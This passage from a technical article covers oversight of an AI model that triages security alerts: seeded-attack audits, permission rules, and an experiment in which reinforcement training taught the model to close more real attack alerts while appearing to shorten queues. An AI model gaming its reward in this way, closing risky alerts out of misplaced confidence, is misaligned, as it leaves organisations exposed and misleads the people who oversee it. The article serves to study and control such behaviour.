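| Attacks it can reveal | Any that raised an alert, including kinds nobody expected | Only kinds the team can stage |
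| Likely error | The reviewer also misses the attack | The staged attacks are easier than real ones |

A SOC needs both seeded attacks and audits, because seeded attacks measure the loss rate on known types and audits can find something new. Neither method finds a real attack that raised no alert. The team can test for such misses by seeding attacks as log records instead of finished alerts, so that an alert appears only if a detection rule matches the attack.

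The team must keep the list of seeds where the model cannot read it and ensure that the response system does not isolate a real computer because of a seed. Afterwards, the team must remove the seeds from the case history and any tuning data, or they will distort later verdicts.

Reviewers can also read closures that look risky, such as those where the attacker wrote the only harmless explanation. They should count these separately, because only the random sample can be used to estimate the overall rate.

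Aaron Bugal of the security vendor Sophos told PCQuest that the first 90 to 180 days are especially important for reviewing autonomous decisions. Sophos says autonomous functions review, resolve and close more than half of the cases in its managed service. For the example SOC, 90 days is a reasonable minimum because, at 45 audits a day, the team would need 67 days to reach the 3,000 clean closures that show an error rate below 0.1%. A SOC with fewer alerts would have to audit a larger share or wait longer.

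### Retraining as a change of authority

A model that closes more alerts after retraining uses more of its authority, even if nobody edits the policy. The evidence that justified its permission to close alerts also came from the old model. Retraining should therefore count as a new request for that permission, and one of Canale's experiments shows why.

He took the small model that he had trained without ten attack types and applied GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes eight answers for each alert, code scores them, and training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. The main part of the score depended on the verdict:

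| Verdict | If the alert comes from an attack | If the alert is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | +1 | −0.5 |
| Needs review | +0.5 | 0 |
| Benign | −1 | +1 |

Let p be the probability that an alert comes from an attack. Leaving aside the smaller rewards for citing the right evidence, a "benign" verdict earns (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p on average, while "needs review" earns 0.5p. Closing therefore pays better when

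1 − 2p > 0.5p, or p < 0.4

A model that followed this reward perfectly would close an alert with a 39% chance of being an attack. Above 50%, "malicious" had a higher expected reward than "needs review", so asking for a review was the best answer only between 40% and 50%. In the earlier cost example, the limit for closing an alert was 0.1%, which is 400 times lower than 40%.

Canale ran GRPO six times from the same supervised model. He tested every version on 170 attack alerts of familiar types, 83 of unseen types and 159 harmless alerts.

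| Training | Familiar attack alerts closed | Unseen attack alerts closed | Harmless alerts closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, one pass (the starting point) | 11% | 36% | 89% |
| GRPO, three runs | 14% to 34% | 57% to 86% | 94% to 99% |
| GRPO with a penalty for drifting from the starting point | 17% | 71% | 95% |
| GRPO with five times the penalty for closing an attack, two runs | 14% and 18% | 43% and 70% | 96% in both |
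| Supervised, two passes | 2% | 13% | 89% |

All six runs raised the rate of wrongful closures for unseen attack types, from 36% to between 43% and 86%. They also closed more harmless alerts, so a manager who looked only at queue length would have seen an improvement. A second pass of ordinary supervised training reduced wrongful closures of attacks and closed almost the same share of harmless alerts.

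Testing only on familiar attacks could also have misled the team into giving the retrained model more authority. In a separate run where the training data included every attack type, GRPO cut wrongful closures from 27% to 16%.

Based on the reward design, Canale hypothesizes that GRPO may have taught the model to close whenever closing had the higher expected reward. The model may also rate unseen attacks as least likely to be attacks, which would lead it to close them. He could not check this hypothesis against the model's own estimate of p, because its stated confidence never varied.

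One experiment raised the penalty for closing an attack from 1 to 5, which lowers the break-even point to about 15%. Closures of unseen attacks fell from 57% to 43% in one pair of runs but rose from 68% to 70% in the other. The higher penalty had no consistent effect partly because GRPO rescales the scores within each group of eight answers. If seven answers ask for a review and one closes an attack, training discourages the closing answer equally strongly under either penalty.

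The experiment is also small. Only 18 to 39 of the 320 groups in each run contained answers with different scores, so each run learned from few examples. Two-thirds of the unseen attack alerts were of one type, emergency access without an incident. The increase in all six runs is solid for this model and these alerts, but it may not hold for other models or alerts.

Research on other tasks has found similar results. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) reports that after reinforcement training, every model tested became much less likely to refuse unanswerable questions. *KARL* (2026) describes a general tendency for training with automatically checked answers to raise a model's confidence and make it abstain less. The effect is not inevitable, since in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), changing the reward for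 "I don't know" directly changed the balance between accuracy and wrong answers.

Reviewing a triage model's permissions therefore includes reviewing its reward. Before training starts, a reviewer should calculate the reward's break-even point and compare it with the SOC's cost limit. Lowering Canale's break-even point to 0.1% would take a penalty of about 1,000 for closing an attack, and the rescaling within groups might cancel much of the penalty's effect. The policy layer still has to enforce its limits, whatever the model has learned.

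### Widening, freezing and withdrawing permissions

The team should write its rules for widening, freezing and withdrawing permissions before deployment, when nobody yet depends on the model. Widening a permission lets the model close another type of alert. Freezing it leaves the permission in the policy but keeps alerts open until someone has investigated. Withdrawing it removes the permission until the model passes the whole procedure again. Software may freeze a permission automatically, but only people should widen one.

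| Event | Response | Condition for closing to resume or expand |
|---|---|---|
| An alert type passes every test | Widen to that type for a fixed term, such as 90 days | Renewal after a test with new attacks |
| New model version, prompt or training run | Freeze, or keep the old version in place while the new one runs without effect | The full procedure, including unseen attack types |
| A log source appears, changes or stops | Freeze the alert types that depend on it | A replay with the new set of logs |
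| An audit finds one closed attack alert | Freeze that alert type and recheck similar closures | A known cause and a replay of the attack |
| Four audit finds in four weeks, or seven seeded attacks closed in one | Withdraw | The full procedure |
| The closure rate leaves its usual range | Freeze the alert types responsible | An explanation that someone has checked |
| A forbidden action succeeds | Withdraw every permission | A repair and the full procedure |

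The numbers in the audit row are for the example SOC, and other teams would have to calculate their own. The fixed term matters because a permission can go out of date even if the software stays the same. *REFINE* (2026) argues that changing criteria are a more fundamental problem for triage than analysts' workload. For instance, a scan that was harmless while a testing firm was under contract becomes suspicious once the contract ends.

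A provider may change the model behind a name without notice. The team can ask for a fixed version and send the model the same test alerts every day. Some verdicts will vary anyway, since Gemini 4 gave different answers even at the setting meant to make them repeatable, so the team must measure the normal variation first.

Adding a log source can accidentally widen a model's authority. In a pipeline like Canale's, which discounts rules that fire often, a new source may make an existing rule fire more. Risk scores then fall, and alerts that used to go straight to analysts may score below 0.9 and reach the model.

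Losing a data source can cause a detection method to miss many more attacks. When Canale removed the records collected from running production systems, the share of attacks that one method found fell from 72% to 28%. Bugal advises testing whether systems keep producing logs under heavy load and abnormal conditions, when an attack may be under way.

The closure rate is easy to monitor but is a poor measure of how many attack alerts the model wrongly closes. If the example model began closing all 10 attack alerts instead of 3, its daily closures would rise only from 894 to 901, well within ordinary variation. Audits are therefore still necessary when the rate is steady. A sudden jump is also worth investigating because a new model version or a change in the queue may have caused it.

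If the example SOC froze every permission at once, its analysts would face the same backlog as during a model outage, and managers would want the freeze lifted quickly. Setting permissions by alert type keeps most freezes small. The person who can lift a freeze should not be the person responsible for the length of the alert queue.
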